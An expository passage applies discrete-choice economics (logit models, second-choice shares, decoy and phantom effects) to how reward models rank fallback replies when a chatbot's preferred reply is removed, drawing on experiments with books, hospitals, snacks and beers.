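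The theorem guarantees that a suitable mixture exists, but finding it could take a lot of data. A table of second-choice shares for 300 options has about 90,000 entries. *Estimating Preferences and Substitution Patterns from Second-Choice Data Alone* (Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis, 2023) proposes fitting the table with as few types as possible. Each type needs only one share per option, so five types for 300 options need about 1,500 numbers. One type gives the plain logit, and each additional type allows more variety in the table.

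They tried this on simulated choices among 45 snacks in six categories, where they knew the true second-choice shares. Their method used the overall shares and the second choices for as few as six snacks to predict the second choices for the rest. With four or more types, it did at least as well as a conventional mixed logit that was given the categories and choices from 250 different menus, but no second choices. The result is encouraging for anyone who can't ask about every option. However, the simulated population had a simple structure by design, and nobody knows in advance how many types a set of chatbot users contains.

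Models are also limited in how close a substitute they can represent. A second-choice share is an average over types, so, as Conlon and Mortimer note, it can't exceed the largest value for any one type. Most supporters of each of two options can switch to the other only if some type chooses little besides those two. In the car-buying data that Conlon and colleagues fitted, about 67% of the buyers of one cargo van went to another. Under the plain logit, a van with 1% of the market would receive about 1% of those buyers.

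### Who receives the fallback

If both types also follow their own weights when they see two films, Comedy A beats each of the other three, Comedy B beats Horror A by 52 to 48 and Horror B by 55 to 45, and Horror A beats Horror B. A reward model trained on an equal number of comparisons for each pair therefore gives Comedy A the highest Bradley-Terry score, followed by Comedy B, Horror A and Horror B.

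This list is right for the group whichever film disappears, because its highest remaining film beats each of the others in pairwise comparisons. For viewers whose preferred film disappears, the list is right only when that film is a comedy. If Horror A disappears, the highest remaining film is Comedy A, but 49% of the people who wanted Horror A would choose Horror B and 28% would choose Comedy A. More comparisons wouldn't fix this, because the list already describes the group correctly.

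In this example the errors affect the smaller type, but they can also affect a majority. In the dinner votes, 60 of the 100 raters wanted beef stew, and the fallback for the group suited only 15 of them.

The choice between the standards depends on what the system knows about the people who receive the fallback, as well as on who they are. The whole group counts when one answer serves everyone, and also when a filter blocks the top reply before a user has seen it. The system knows only that this user sent the prompt, and she might belong to any type. Option k's share of the group after the removal is

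$$s_k + s_j D_{j \to k}$$

which adds the people who move to k to those who had already chosen it. Without Comedy A, that gives Comedy B 40% and Horror A 34%.

For a user who has picked an option and then lost it, the second-choice share is a better guide than the group's order, because her choice is evidence about her type. If she chose Horror A, the chance that she is a horror fan rises from 40% to 77%. If she chose it on two separate occasions, and only her type links the two choices, the chance rises to 94%.

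Users who ask for something else need a third calculation. Someone who sees Comedy A and turns it down hasn't lost her first choice, and her refusal suggests that she isn't a comedy fan. If turning it down means that she would have picked another film from the full menu, the right figure is s_k/(1 − s_j), each film's share among people who did not choose Comedy A. This is Luce's formula, which is exactly right here although it misjudged the people who wanted Comedy A. It puts Horror A first with 39%, ahead of Comedy B with 33%.

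The right fallback for the same missing film can thus be Comedy B or Horror A, depending on whether the viewer wanted the film or refused it. These calculations all assume that losing an option doesn't change how anyone ranks the rest, so they don't cover cases like the library's opening hours, where removing one reply was evidence that another was false. A standard reward model can use a user's earlier choice or refusal only if the prompt mentions it.

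## What people chose when their first choice was removed

The film recommender was an invented example. To learn what real people fall back on, researchers have to remove their first choice and record what they pick next. Economists have done this with books, hospitals and snacks, mostly because regulators want to know which firms compete for the same customers.

### Ten books

Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025), in *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, ran the cleanest of these tests. They showed 9,265 people ten bestsellers (four mysteries, three fantasy novels and three self-help books) and asked which one they would buy. They then removed the chosen book and asked each person to pick again from the other nine. Prices and list positions varied at random between participants but stayed the same for both choices. The researchers fitted several models to the first choices only, then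 checked how well each predicted the second choices.

These are the results for readers who first chose the self-help book *Dopamine Detox*:

| Second choice | Observed | Plain logit | Model using book attributes | Model using reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Believe Everything You Think* (self-help) | 35.3% | 14.3% | 22.0% | 26.6% |
| *The Art of Letting Go* (self-help) | 24.9% | 10.6% | 14.2% | 16.9% |
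| *Please Tell Me* (mystery) | 11.2% | 17.1% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| *The Inmate* (mystery) | 9.4% | 14.7% | 13.1% | 12.3% |
| The other five books | 19.4% | 43.4% | 35.3% | 30.8% |

Six in ten of these readers moved to another self-help book, but the plain logit predicted that only one in four would. It ranked *Please Tell Me* first because that was the most popular book, and it would do so whichever other book was removed. When *Please Tell Me* itself was removed, the logit correctly ranked *The Inmate*, another mystery, first, but it predicted that 15.3% of readers would choose it, and 32.5% did.

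The two richer models are mixed logits. One lets readers differ in how they feel about a book's length and publication year. For the other, Compiani and colleagues used a pretrained language model to turn customer reviews into lists of numbers, reduced these to a few main dimensions, and let readers differ in their taste for two of them. Although this model had no genre data, one of the two dimensions separated fiction from non-fiction, and the other helped to separate kinds of fiction.

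The researchers scored each model by the root mean square error (RMSE) between its predicted and observed second-choice shares, a measure that counts large misses more heavily than small ones. The RMSE was 9.1 percentage points for the plain logit, 11.7% lower for the model with attributes and 23% lower for the model with reviews. The same language model reduced the error by only 4.3% when given titles and by 17% when given publishers' descriptions, so longer texts contained more information about which books were substitutes.

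The best model put the five most common second choices of *Dopamine Detox* readers in the right order, but it underestimated how many would stay with self-help, predicting only 44%. For readers of the fantasy novel *The Ashes & The Star-Cursed King*, all three models wrongly predicted that *Please Tell Me* would be the most common second choice. Only 8.0% chose it, while 27.5% chose *The Serpent & The Wings of Night*, from the same series, and 24.3% chose the third fantasy title. Compiani and colleagues think the first choices varied too little to show what readers of some books would choose instead.

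*Please Tell Me* was a poor fallback for readers whose first choice was removed, but it was probably the most popular book in the group. The logit's predictions imply that about 15% of all participants chose it first, compared with 8% for *The Serpent & The Wings of Night* and 5% for the removed novel. If everyone else had kept their choice, *Please Tell Me* would still have led *The Serpent & The Wings of Night* by about 15% to 9% after the displaced readers switched.

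These errors were hard to detect from first choices alone. The training loss, which measures how much probability a model gives to the choices people made, was less than 0.002 per participant lower for the review model than for the plain logit. The review model therefore gave the chosen book a probability only about 0.2% higher in relative terms, but its error on second choices was 23% smaller. The small difference in fit was still useful, because the model that fit first choices best, after a penalty for complexity, also predicted second choices best.

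The participants spent no money, although they did respond to prices and tended to pick genres they had earlier named as favourites. Each person chose twice within minutes, so some may have stayed with a genre to be consistent. No separate group saw only nine books from the start, so the data can't show whether losing a book changed how readers ranked the others.

### Six hospital closures

When a hospital closes, its patients actually have to choose another. In *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021) studied six American hospitals that closed suddenly after four natural disasters. An earthquake closed one in Santa Monica in 1994, tornadoes destroyed one in Georgia in 2007 and one in Oklahoma in 2013, and Superstorm Sandy closed three in New York in 2012.

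The researchers couldn't ask each patient which hospital she would have used, so they inferred the second-choice shares from changes in market share. For example, if the closed hospital had 20% of local patients and another hospital's share rose from 10% to 16%, that hospital gained 6 of the 20 points, or 30%. This estimate is correct only if nothing else changed the shares in the meantime.

Raval and colleagues compared 94 such flows with the predictions of eight logit models they had fitted to patients' choices before the disasters. The simplest model used only market shares. Others added travel time, diagnosis, age and hospital features. The most flexible sorted patients into small groups by postcode, severity of illness, age and diagnosis, and gave each group its own market shares.

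All eight models predicted too little movement to the hospitals that received the most patients. Where a hospital took in 20% of the displaced patients, the model with small groups predicted about 15% on average. Some patients may have postponed planned treatment after a disaster, so the researchers repeated the test with only emergency, urgent and maternity admissions. In that test, the simplest model's shortfall grew by about 6 percentage points for every additional 10 percentage points of the displaced patients that a hospital received. The shortfall grew by about 4 percentage points for the models that included both the patient's location and a separate baseline for each hospital.

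The model with small patient groups predicted individuals' hospital choices much better than a model with only travel time and hospital baselines, but the two predicted the flows of patients after the closure about equally well. The group model predicted too many moves to distant hospitals and too few to nearby ones, possibly because the closed hospital's patients disliked travelling more than other people of the same age, postcode and diagnosis. Hospital records don't include that information.

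To test this idea, Raval and colleagues added a random coefficient on travel time, which lets patients with the same records differ in how much they mind travelling. This reduced the bias against large flows by 20 to 25%. However, they set the size of these differences using data from after the closures. In one version they tuned it on all the disasters together, and in another they tested each disaster with a value tuned on the rest. The improvement suggests that hidden differences in taste explain part of the error, but it doesn't show that anyone could have measured them before a hospital closed.

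### Did patients follow their doctors?

Another possible explanation is that doctors changed hospitals. If a surgeon moves to another hospital after a closure and her patients follow, the closure has made that hospital more attractive as well as removing an option. A model of patients' earlier choices could not predict this, however well it described their tastes.

This probably happened in New York. After NYU Langone closed, Lenox Hill Hospital welcomed its doctors, and NYU's regular doctors made 45% of their admissions there over the next two months. The group model predicted that Lenox Hill would receive 7.0% of the displaced patients, but it received 20.0%. This was the only large flow from NYU that the model underpredicted, so the doctors could account for most of the error there.

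Raval and colleagues did not find a similar pattern among doctors from the other two New York hospitals, and they had no data on doctors in the other states. But doctors can affect where patients go without moving to a particular hospital themselves. Admissions by the regular doctors of the three New York hospitals fell by 60% to 94%, so many patients may have needed a new doctor with different referral habits.

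Doctors' habits can also mislead a model even when no doctor moves. In an example from Raval and colleagues, half the patients see a doctor who sends 40% of them to the hospital that will close, 30% to hospital A and 30% to hospital B. The other half see a doctor who sends 60% to the closing hospital, 40% to B and none to A. Luce's rule, fitted to all patients together, predicts that 30% of displaced patients will go to A. If each doctor instead divides displaced patients between the remaining hospitals in the same proportions as before, only 20% go to A. The doctors act as hidden types, like the comedy and horror fans.

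Other explanations fit the data less well. If crowding had caused the errors, the models should have predicted too many patients for the five New York hospitals that filled up after the storm, but they predicted too few for three of them and the right number for the other two. Damage to homes could have changed where people sought care, but the models underpredicted large flows of patients even more when the researchers left out the worst-hit areas.

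The hospital data alone can't separate patients' preferences from their doctors' movements. The book experiment involved no doctors, yet the plain logit made the same kind of error, predicting that too few people would choose the closest substitutes and too many would choose everything else. Doctors therefore can't be the only source of this kind of error, although they may have made it larger in New York.

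### The Slotervaart bankruptcy

The closure of Amsterdam's Slotervaart Hospital, which went bankrupt in October 2018, seemed to offer a better test. In 2025, researchers in the Netherlands used it to compare six methods of predicting where patients would go. They included only patients newly referred by their family doctor, since these patients had no specialist to follow to another hospital. They analyzed cataracts, ear, nose and throat conditions, and intestinal cancer separately. They fitted each method to referrals from January 2016 to mid-2018 and tested it on referrals from 2019 and 2020.

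One method divided patients by market share. Three were versions of the logit: a conditional logit, a mixed logit, and a LASSO, which shrinks weak effects towards zero. The other two, random forests and gradient boosting, combine the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. The researchers measured the mean absolute difference (MAD), the average size of the gap between predicted and observed second-choice shares. They reported a MAD of about 4 percentage points for the random forest and as much as 48 for market shares, and recommended random forests to regulators.

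Inconsistencies in the study's reported figures give reasons to doubt this result. The reported RMSE is far below the MAD for all six methods (about 1 point against 4 for the random forest), but an RMSE can't be smaller than a MAD calculated from the same errors. If two predictions miss by 1 and 7 points, for example, the MAD is 4 and the RMSE is 5. The hospital's size also differs between the text and tables, with its share of intestinal cancer referrals given as 1% in one place and 10.8% in another.

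A more serious problem concerns what the researchers counted as the observed flows. They used the same calculation as Raval and colleagues, which relies on market shares staying stable apart from the closure. The shares of cataract referrals were far from stable:

| Provider | Share before | Share after | Implied share of Slotervaart's patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slotervaart | 5.8% | 0% | – |
| Largest independent clinic | 15.2% | 24.5% | 160% |
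| Teaching hospital | 27.6% | 22.5% | −88% |
| A general hospital | 5.2% | 2.2% | −52% |

The figures of 160% for a clinic and −88% for a hospital cannot be true shares of the patients who lost their hospital. Patients were also moving between providers for other reasons, in a period that included the start of the pandemic, and Slotervaart's 5.8% share was too small for the effect of its closure to stand out. Applying the market-share method to the full list of cataract providers gives a MAD of 48 points, which matches the reported figure, and an RMSE of 69, about four times the reported one. Most of that error comes from the three providers in the table, so it is weak evidence of where Slotervaart's patients went. The American closures are less vulnerable to this problem, because the hospitals had between 9% and 50% of local patients and the researchers measured the new shares within about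 a year.

A random forest also seems unlikely to come within 4 points of such figures using only data from before the closure. Most likely, its inputs revealed which hospital each patient chose. The researchers report one distance and one travel time for each patient, and note that the tree-based methods don't need a list of all the hospitals a patient could have chosen. If the distance, travel time and hospital type describe the hospital the patient went to, a model can infer the hospital from them. For example, there was only one teaching hospital, so a patient whose record listed a teaching hospital must have gone there. This would explain why the random forest named the right hospital for 94 to 96% of patients after the closure, while the conditional logit did so for 44 to 64%.

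The Amsterdam results therefore don't show that random forests can predict fallbacks or settle whether doctors caused the errors in the American study. Restricting the data to new referrals is still a good idea, but it would work better with a larger hospital, a shorter period and inputs that describe every available hospital.

### Snacks and cars

Conlon and Mortimer (2010), in *Effects of Product Availability*, took popular snacks out of 60 vending machines in Chicago office buildings for two to three weeks at a time. They removed one product in six of the eight trials and a pair of products in the other two. A card in the empty slot told customers that the product was temporarily unavailable. The researchers then compared sales with those in other weeks when products that seemed unlikely to be substitutes for the removed ones had sold equally well.

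When Snickers was missing, weekly sales of Twix rose by 58.4% and sales of Peanut M&Ms by 32.9%. A mixed logit that let customers differ in their taste for salt, sugar and fat predicted increases of 8.7% and 9.9%. This is the same error as with the books and hospitals, even though Conlon and Mortimer had fitted the model to all their data, including the weeks without Snickers.

Conlon and Mortimer suggest that the model lacked some features that customers care about, such as whether a snack contains peanuts. Sorting snacks into categories wouldn't fully solve this. Salted peanuts gained sales when either Snickers or Doritos was missing, but Snickers and Doritos didn't replace each other, so it is unclear which category peanuts belong in. They also point out that the model still applies Luce's rule within each type, so it may spread displaced customers too evenly.

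The observed increases are noisy. The five products that gained most sold a combined 370 more units a week, which is more than the 323 Snickers bars the machines had been selling, so some of the increase must have come from other changes in demand. Sales of Skittles fell by 25%, which is also unlikely to have been caused by removing Snickers. The gap between the observed 58% and the predicted 9% for Twix is large, but it is not an exact measure of the model's error.

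The experiment also shows why ordinary sales data contain little information about fallbacks. Snickers and Twix were almost always in stock together, so the machines rarely recorded what customers bought when one was missing. When Conlon and Mortimer refitted the mixed logit without the weeks from the chocolate removals, its estimate of how much customers differ in their taste for sugar fell by almost half. The model needed data from some removals to estimate how strongly customers who like sweet snacks stick to sweet snacks.

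Surveys can ask car buyers what they would have bought if their model had been unavailable. Compiani and colleagues credit Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes with showing, in a 2004 paper on the new-car market, that these second choices help to estimate which buyers switch to which cars. Second choices can be concentrated on one alternative, as with the cargo vans described earlier, where about two-thirds of one van's buyers chose the same other van. But economists usually train the model on the survey answers, which leaves fewer answers for testing what it would have predicted from first choices alone.

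Making an option slightly worse is not a reliable test of what happens when it disappears. In their later work on diversion ratios, Conlon and Mortimer used a model of car demand to compare removing a car with raising its price slightly. The estimated share of lost buyers who would buy no new car was about 30% lower after a removal than after a price rise. A small price rise drives away only the buyers who were already close to leaving, while a removal affects everyone who wanted the car.

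### From products to replies

As with the films, no single list suits everyone who loses their first choice. Among readers who lost *Dopamine Detox*, 35.3% moved to the self-help book *Don't Believe Everything You Think* and 4.2% to the fantasy novel *The Serpent & The Wings of Night*. Among those who lost *The Ashes & The Star-Cursed King*, 5.2% moved to the self-help book and 27.5% to the fantasy novel. The same would be true of a reward model's list of replies if users' tastes were as divided.

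The sizes of the errors don't carry over to reward models in the same way, because the economists fitted their models to top-1 choices, whereas most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, which can avoid the vote-splitting described earlier. The participants in the book experiment didn't compare the books in pairs, so we don't know whether Bradley-Terry scores would also have ranked *Please Tell Me* first.

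Some of these errors would also be harmless in best-of-n. The plain logit predicted that far too few readers of *Please Tell Me* would choose *The Inmate*. But it still ranked *The Inmate* first among the remaining books, so a system picking one replacement for those readers would have picked correctly.

How much people's tastes differ depends on the request. People who ask for a story, a dinner recipe or a holiday plan may divide into groups much as readers do. People who ask for the boiling point of ethanol all want the same correct answer, so if one good reply is removed, nearly all of them should choose another correct one. Hospital patients differ in where they live, which matters for some chatbot requests but not many others.

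Another difference is that readers, patients and office workers chose for themselves, while a rater usually judges replies that somebody else will use. Even a perfect record of what raters choose when their first choice is removed would describe users only if the two groups have similar tastes.

The review model's results are more encouraging, because it found close substitutes from text alone, without data on anyone's second choices. A reward model also converts a reply into a long list of numbers before reducing them to a score, so it may already contain information about which replies appeal to the same people. To use that information, developers would have to let the score depend on the user's tastes. As the fantasy novel shows, this can still fail for options that few people choose.

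Developers would also need to test second choices, because they usually check a reward model on comparisons held out of training. In the book experiment, two models that fitted first choices almost equally well differed by 23% in their error on second choices. A reward model could likewise do well on held-out comparisons and still rank fallbacks poorly for people who lose their favourite.

The book experiment would be easy to repeat with replies. Developers could show raters several replies, remove the one each rater picks, ask for another choice, and check how often it is the reply with the next-highest score. They should also show some raters the shorter list from the start. If those raters order the remaining replies differently from raters with the same tastes who saw the full list, then seeing the removed reply changed the choice.

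## Decoys, and options that are seen but unavailable

Similar options usually take support from one another, as the red and blue buses did. But adding an option sometimes raises the share of the option it most resembles, which can't happen if everyone has a fixed ranking. People's choices can also shift because of an option they have seen but can't have. A user is in that position when an assistant withdraws the reply she wanted.

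### How an inferior option helps a similar one

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, rolls of film and television sets. Each option had two attributes. In one example, a six-pack of beer with a quality rating of 50 out of 100 costs $1.80, and one rated 70 costs $2.60. They then add a third six-pack, which also costs $1.80 but is rated 40. It is clearly worse than the first beer, but not clearly worse than the second, which costs more. The third beer is a decoy, the first is its target, and the second is the competitor.

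Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys, but adding one raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. When 93 of the students answered again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, probably because many of them repeated their earlier answers.

The size of the effect depended on which attribute made the decoy worse than the target. Decoys that were worse on the target's weak attribute, like the beer with a rating of 40, raised the target's share by 13 points. Decoys that matched the target on that attribute but were worse on its strong one, like a beer with a rating of 50 that cost $2.20, raised it by only 4 points.

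These results violate *regularity*, the condition that adding an option never raises another option's share. In symbols, if menu M′ contains everything in menu M and more, then for every option A in M

$$P(A, M) \ge P(A, M')$$

Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2020), in *Deviations of rational choice*, call regularity the weakest form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. As late as 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted.

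Any group whose members have fixed rankings satisfies regularity. Someone who picks the target from all three options ranks it above the competitor, so she also picks it when the decoy is absent. At least as many people therefore pick the target from the pair as from all three. If the students who saw the decoy car had the same tastes as those who didn't, at least 22 in every 100 would pick the target from three cars but its competitor from two. Adding more types of people, as in a mixed logit, can't explain this. The similarity effect, by contrast, violates Luce's condition but is compatible with fixed rankings.

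In the compromise effect, an option gains share because a new option makes it the middle choice. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) found that brands tended to gain share this way. Both this effect and the decoy effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others, so both could be stronger among raters who have to explain their verdicts.

A compromise effect can occur without violating regularity. Suppose 50 of 100 shoppers buy a £100 camera and 50 buy a £200 one. A £400 camera is then added and attracts 20 buyers, all from the £100 model. The £200 camera now leads the £100 one by 50 to 30, which violates Luce's condition, but its share hasn't risen. Regularity fails only if more than 50 shoppers buy the £200 camera.

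### The dispute over its strength

In 2014, a group of marketing researchers questioned whether the decoy effect mattered outside experiments that describe options with numbers. They reported that it did not usually occur when people tasted a drink or saw a hotel room's quality in a photograph. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product. Only 11 succeeded reliably, fewer than expected given the size of the experiments. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced the effect.

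The researchers who ran the 1982 experiment replied that the decoy effect occurs only when the chooser is nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor and cares about both attributes to a similar degree. The decoy also can't be too unattractive, and it must be easy to recognize as worse than the target.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but depends on how the options are presented and how they differ. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, found it across a range of displays, although its size varied with the order of the options and whether they appeared as numbers or graphics. Brendl and colleagues (2023), in *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli*, found it when the options differed in a visible quantity, such as the volume of a bottle. When the options differed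 in a quality with no natural scale, such as colour, the effect reversed, and the decoy made people less likely to choose its target.

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, separates two measures that earlier arguments often confused. Decoys and compromises reliably change an option's share relative to its competitor's, but they have only a weak effect on its share of all choices. The evidence against Luce's condition is therefore much stronger than the evidence against regularity.

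Some evidence also comes from real purchases. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found that British wine buyers favoured wines that were both better and cheaper than others on offer, and that frequent buyers showed less of this bias. But the study used purchase records, which can't directly show what the same customers would have bought without the inferior wines.

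Chatbot replies differ mostly in ways that are hard to put on a scale, such as tone, clarity and choice of examples. Yang and Lynn's result for verbal descriptions suggests that decoys would affect choices between replies less than they affected choices between beers described by two numbers. A small effect can still change which reply comes second if raters are almost evenly divided between the candidates.

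### Options people can see but can't have

A *phantom* is an option that looks real but is unavailable when someone makes a decision. Farquhar and Pratkanis (1993) discuss the term in *Decision Structuring with Phantom Alternatives*. In most experiments the phantom is better than the target, whereas an ordinary decoy is worse. *Testing alternative explanations of phantom decoy effects* (Pettibone and Wedell, 2007) describes an effect in which more people choose the target after learning that the better option is unavailable, though one might expect the phantom to make the target look bad.

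The usual explanation, according to *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, is that people judge the remaining options against the phantom, the option they can't have. The target is only slightly worse than the phantom, while the competitor is much worse in one respect and much better in another. If losses count for more than gains of the same size, the comparison hurts the competitor more than the target.

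To find out whether removal itself changes a person's ranking, researchers need to compare people who lose an option with people who never had it. Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2009), in *Could Ralph Nader's Entrance and Exit Have Helped Al Gore?*, came close to this in an experiment with three beers:

| Beer | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor | $4.40 | 63 |
| Target | $6.50 | 74 |
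| Phantom | $6.00 | 74 |

In a preliminary test, 33 students saw only the competitor and the target, and 42% chose the target. In the main experiment, 54 students saw all three beers but learned immediately that the phantom was unavailable, and 45% chose the target. Another 55 students chose from all three before learning that the phantom was unavailable. When they chose again, 64% chose the target.

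A reward model trained on comparisons between the competitor and the target would rank the competitor first, because the competitor won 58 to 42 in the preliminary test. That would be the wrong fallback for students who had seen the phantom as a real option and then lost it. Just seeing an unavailable beer made little difference here, so the larger change seems to come from having considered the beer as a possible choice.

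The same experiment shows how removal can distort second-choice shares. When all three beers were available, 76% of the students chose the phantom, 20% the competitor and 4% the target. If everyone had a fixed ranking and the groups had the same tastes, the target should have ended up with 45% of the students after the phantom was removed, as it did in the group that could never choose the phantom. Since 4% had already chosen the target, the other 41% would have had to come from the 76% who chose the phantom, so 54% of the phantom's supporters should have moved to the target. In fact, 79% of the phantom's supporters did.

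The same calculation works for the other experiments by Hedgcock and colleagues in which the phantom was the most popular first choice:

| Options | Target's share, phantom never available | Target's share, phantom withdrawn after a choice | Phantom's supporters who should move to the target | Phantom's supporters who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political candidates, first study | 19% | 39% | 26% | 54% |
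| Health plans, cruises, homes and cars | 34% | 50% | 47% | 59% |
| Political candidates, second study | 39% | 60% | 48% | 79% |
| Beers | 45% | 64% | 54% | 79% |

In every row, more people moved to the similar option than fixed rankings would predict. The excess ranges from 12 to 31 percentage points, but the individual figures are imprecise because each experiment had only 48 to 118 participants. In three of the four rows, the most common second choice among the phantom's supporters also differs from the prediction.

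This makes the experiment with ten books harder to interpret. Differences in taste probably explain much of why readers who lost *Dopamine Detox* stayed with self-help, but losing a self-help book may also have made its genre more important to them.

The effect occurs even when people don't state an initial choice. In the second study with political candidates, some participants only thought about which of the three they preferred before one became unavailable. The target then received 54% of their choices, compared with 60% among those who had stated an initial choice and 39% in the control group.

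Even a decoy that nobody chooses can continue to help its target after it is removed. In another beer experiment, the third beer cost the same as the target and was slightly worse. Nobody chose it, and only one person changed their choice when it disappeared. Yet 87% of this group chose the target at the end, compared with 68% of those who knew from the start that the third beer was unavailable.

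Hedgcock and colleagues think that considering a high-quality option makes people care more about quality. In the main beer experiment, students who had lost the phantom rated quality as more important than price, while those who had never been able to choose it rated the two about equally. The students gave these ratings after their final choice, so they may have been justifying that choice. The researchers consider this unlikely but can't rule it out.

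### Conflicting results

Scarpi and Pizzi (2013), in *The Impact of Phantom Decoys on Choices and Perceptions*, distinguish phantoms that people know to be unavailable from those they discover to be unavailable only after trying to choose them. Known phantoms helped the target, especially when the two were close together, while phantoms discovered to be unavailable helped the competitor, especially when they were far from the target. The second finding contradicts the results for beers and candidates, in which people moved towards the target after losing an option they had been free to choose.

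The explanation people receive might account for some of the difference. Hedgcock and colleagues deliberately used neutral reasons, such as a shop forgetting to order a beer, and warn that other reasons could change the result. Someone who feels misled may avoid anything that resembles the missing option. Scarpi and Pizzi found that whether people knew in advance that an option was unavailable also affected how fair they thought the situation was and their willingness to buy again.

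In *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026) let wild wallabies eat three foods for two days, then put a wire mesh lid over one of them. The wallabies became more likely to switch away from the food most similar to the covered one. This result is hard to interpret because wallabies in another part of the experiment rarely chose the supposedly better food when all three were available.

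There is also a rational explanation for effects in both directions. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* considers a chooser who has no idea how good three options are but can see that B is better than D. Before this comparison, B has a 50% chance of being better than A. Of the six possible orders of the three options, three put B above D:

- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D

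B is above A in two of these three orderings, so the chance that B is better than A is now 2 in 3. An inferior decoy therefore gives the chooser a reason to prefer its target. By the same reasoning, if she sees that a phantom is better than B, the chance that B is better than A drops to 1 in 3. This analysis predicts that phantoms make their targets less likely to be chosen, which fits the results for phantoms discovered late but not the larger number of experiments in which targets were chosen more often.

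Whether these effects change which fallback a user prefers depends on what she has seen. If a filter blocks the top reply before it reaches her, it can't act as a phantom, and comparisons made without it are a reasonable guide. But if an assistant proposes a travel plan and then discovers that the flight is full, the user has already considered that plan. She may now care more about whatever made it attractive, or she may be annoyed and want something different. The experimental results are too mixed for a developer to assume either reaction.

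### Context in comparison data

Most raters see two replies at a time, so no third reply can act as a decoy within the comparison. This is an advantage of pairwise data, but a developer can lose it by constructing the pairs from choices among three or more replies.

In a direct comparison, the target car, whose share rose from 44% to 66%, loses to its competitor by 56 to 44, and a Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.24 lower. Suppose instead that raters choose from all three cars, none of them picks the decoy, and the developer records each choice as a win over every rejected option. The target then beats the competitor by 66 to 34 and scores 0.66 higher. The decoy has reversed their order, even though the training data look like ordinary pairs.

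An inferior reply can also distort the scores without influencing any rater. Huber and colleagues point out that if everyone prefers the target to the decoy, a model that puts all options on one scale needs an infinite gap between them. But if people disagree about whether the competitor is better than the decoy, the gap between those two must be finite, as must the gap between the target and the competitor. No single scale can fit all three gaps, so fitting a Bradley-Terry model produces a compromise in which the target's wins over the decoy raise its score. The near-copy b2 in the earlier voting example had the same effect, moving b ahead of a although every voter's ranking stayed the same.

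Earlier comparisons may also provide context. A rater who has just read several detailed replies may judge the next pair differently from one who has just read short ones. In a conversation, the rater can also see the replies that came before the two candidates.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often form their preferences on the spot from whatever the situation brings to mind. They expect this mainly when questions are ambiguous or about values, and think many judgements between clearly better and worse replies are stable. In two datasets of human ratings, excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that unstable judgements can affect the results, but not that decoys or missing replies cause the instability.

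AI raters are sensitive to context too. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 language models choices between a standard product and a more expensive one of higher quality. Cues in the prompts framed the purchase as either a treat or a practical necessity. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product after a treat cue. Cues attached to earlier products in the prompt also changed choices in a later question that had no cue of its own. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably less sensitive.

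These experiments used menus of two products and never removed one, so they tested neither decoys nor fallbacks. But they give a reason not to assume that AI raters would react to phantoms as people do. Hedgcock and colleagues explain the human reaction by a change in how much people care about each attribute. In these experiments, the models' choices changed in the same direction as people's, but apparently for different reasons. When Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov measured attention to price and quality in ten of the models, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed the human pattern of less attention to price and more to quality after a cue that suggested a treat.

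The test suggested for the book experiment compares raters who lose a reply with raters who never saw it, and it would work for both people and AI systems. A developer could add a third group that sees the reply marked as unavailable from the start, to test whether seeing a reply is enough to change a rater's choice or whether the rater must first have considered it a real option.

### Letting scores depend on the menu

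A model can represent decoy effects if an option's score is allowed to change with the other options on the menu. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, start from a formula that splits the score of option j in menu M into parts:

$$u_j(M) = v_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{k} v_j(\{k\}) + \sum_{k,l} v_j(\{k,l\}) + \dots$$

The first term is j's value on its own. Each term in the first sum is the effect on j of one other option k, and each term in the second is the additional effect of two others together. The sums cover every other option in the menu, and the formula continues with larger groups, up to all of them at once. Choice probabilities follow the same rule as in the plain logit, with $e^{u_j(M)}$ as the weights.

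If every term after the first is zero, the model is the plain logit. The term $v_j(\{k\})$ is positive when k is a decoy whose target is j, and negative when k is a similar option that takes votes from j. A compromise effect appears as a positive $v_j(\{k,l\})$, because j becomes the middle option only when both extremes, k and l, are present.

The target car's score minus the competitor's was −0.24 without the decoy and 0.66 with it. If we ignore the effects of pairs of options, the decoy must have raised the target's score by 0.90 more than the competitor's. We can infer only this difference from the choices, because raising every score by the same amount wouldn't change them.

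Pairwise comparisons can't reveal these effects. When the menu contains only A and B, the score gap is

$$v_A(\varnothing) + v_A(\{B\}) - v_B(\varnothing) - v_B(\{A\})$$

Every comparison of A with B has the same four terms, so developers can't tell from the data how much of the gap between them comes from the options themselves and how much from their effects on each other. To learn how a third option affects the choice, developers need choices between A and B both with and without it.

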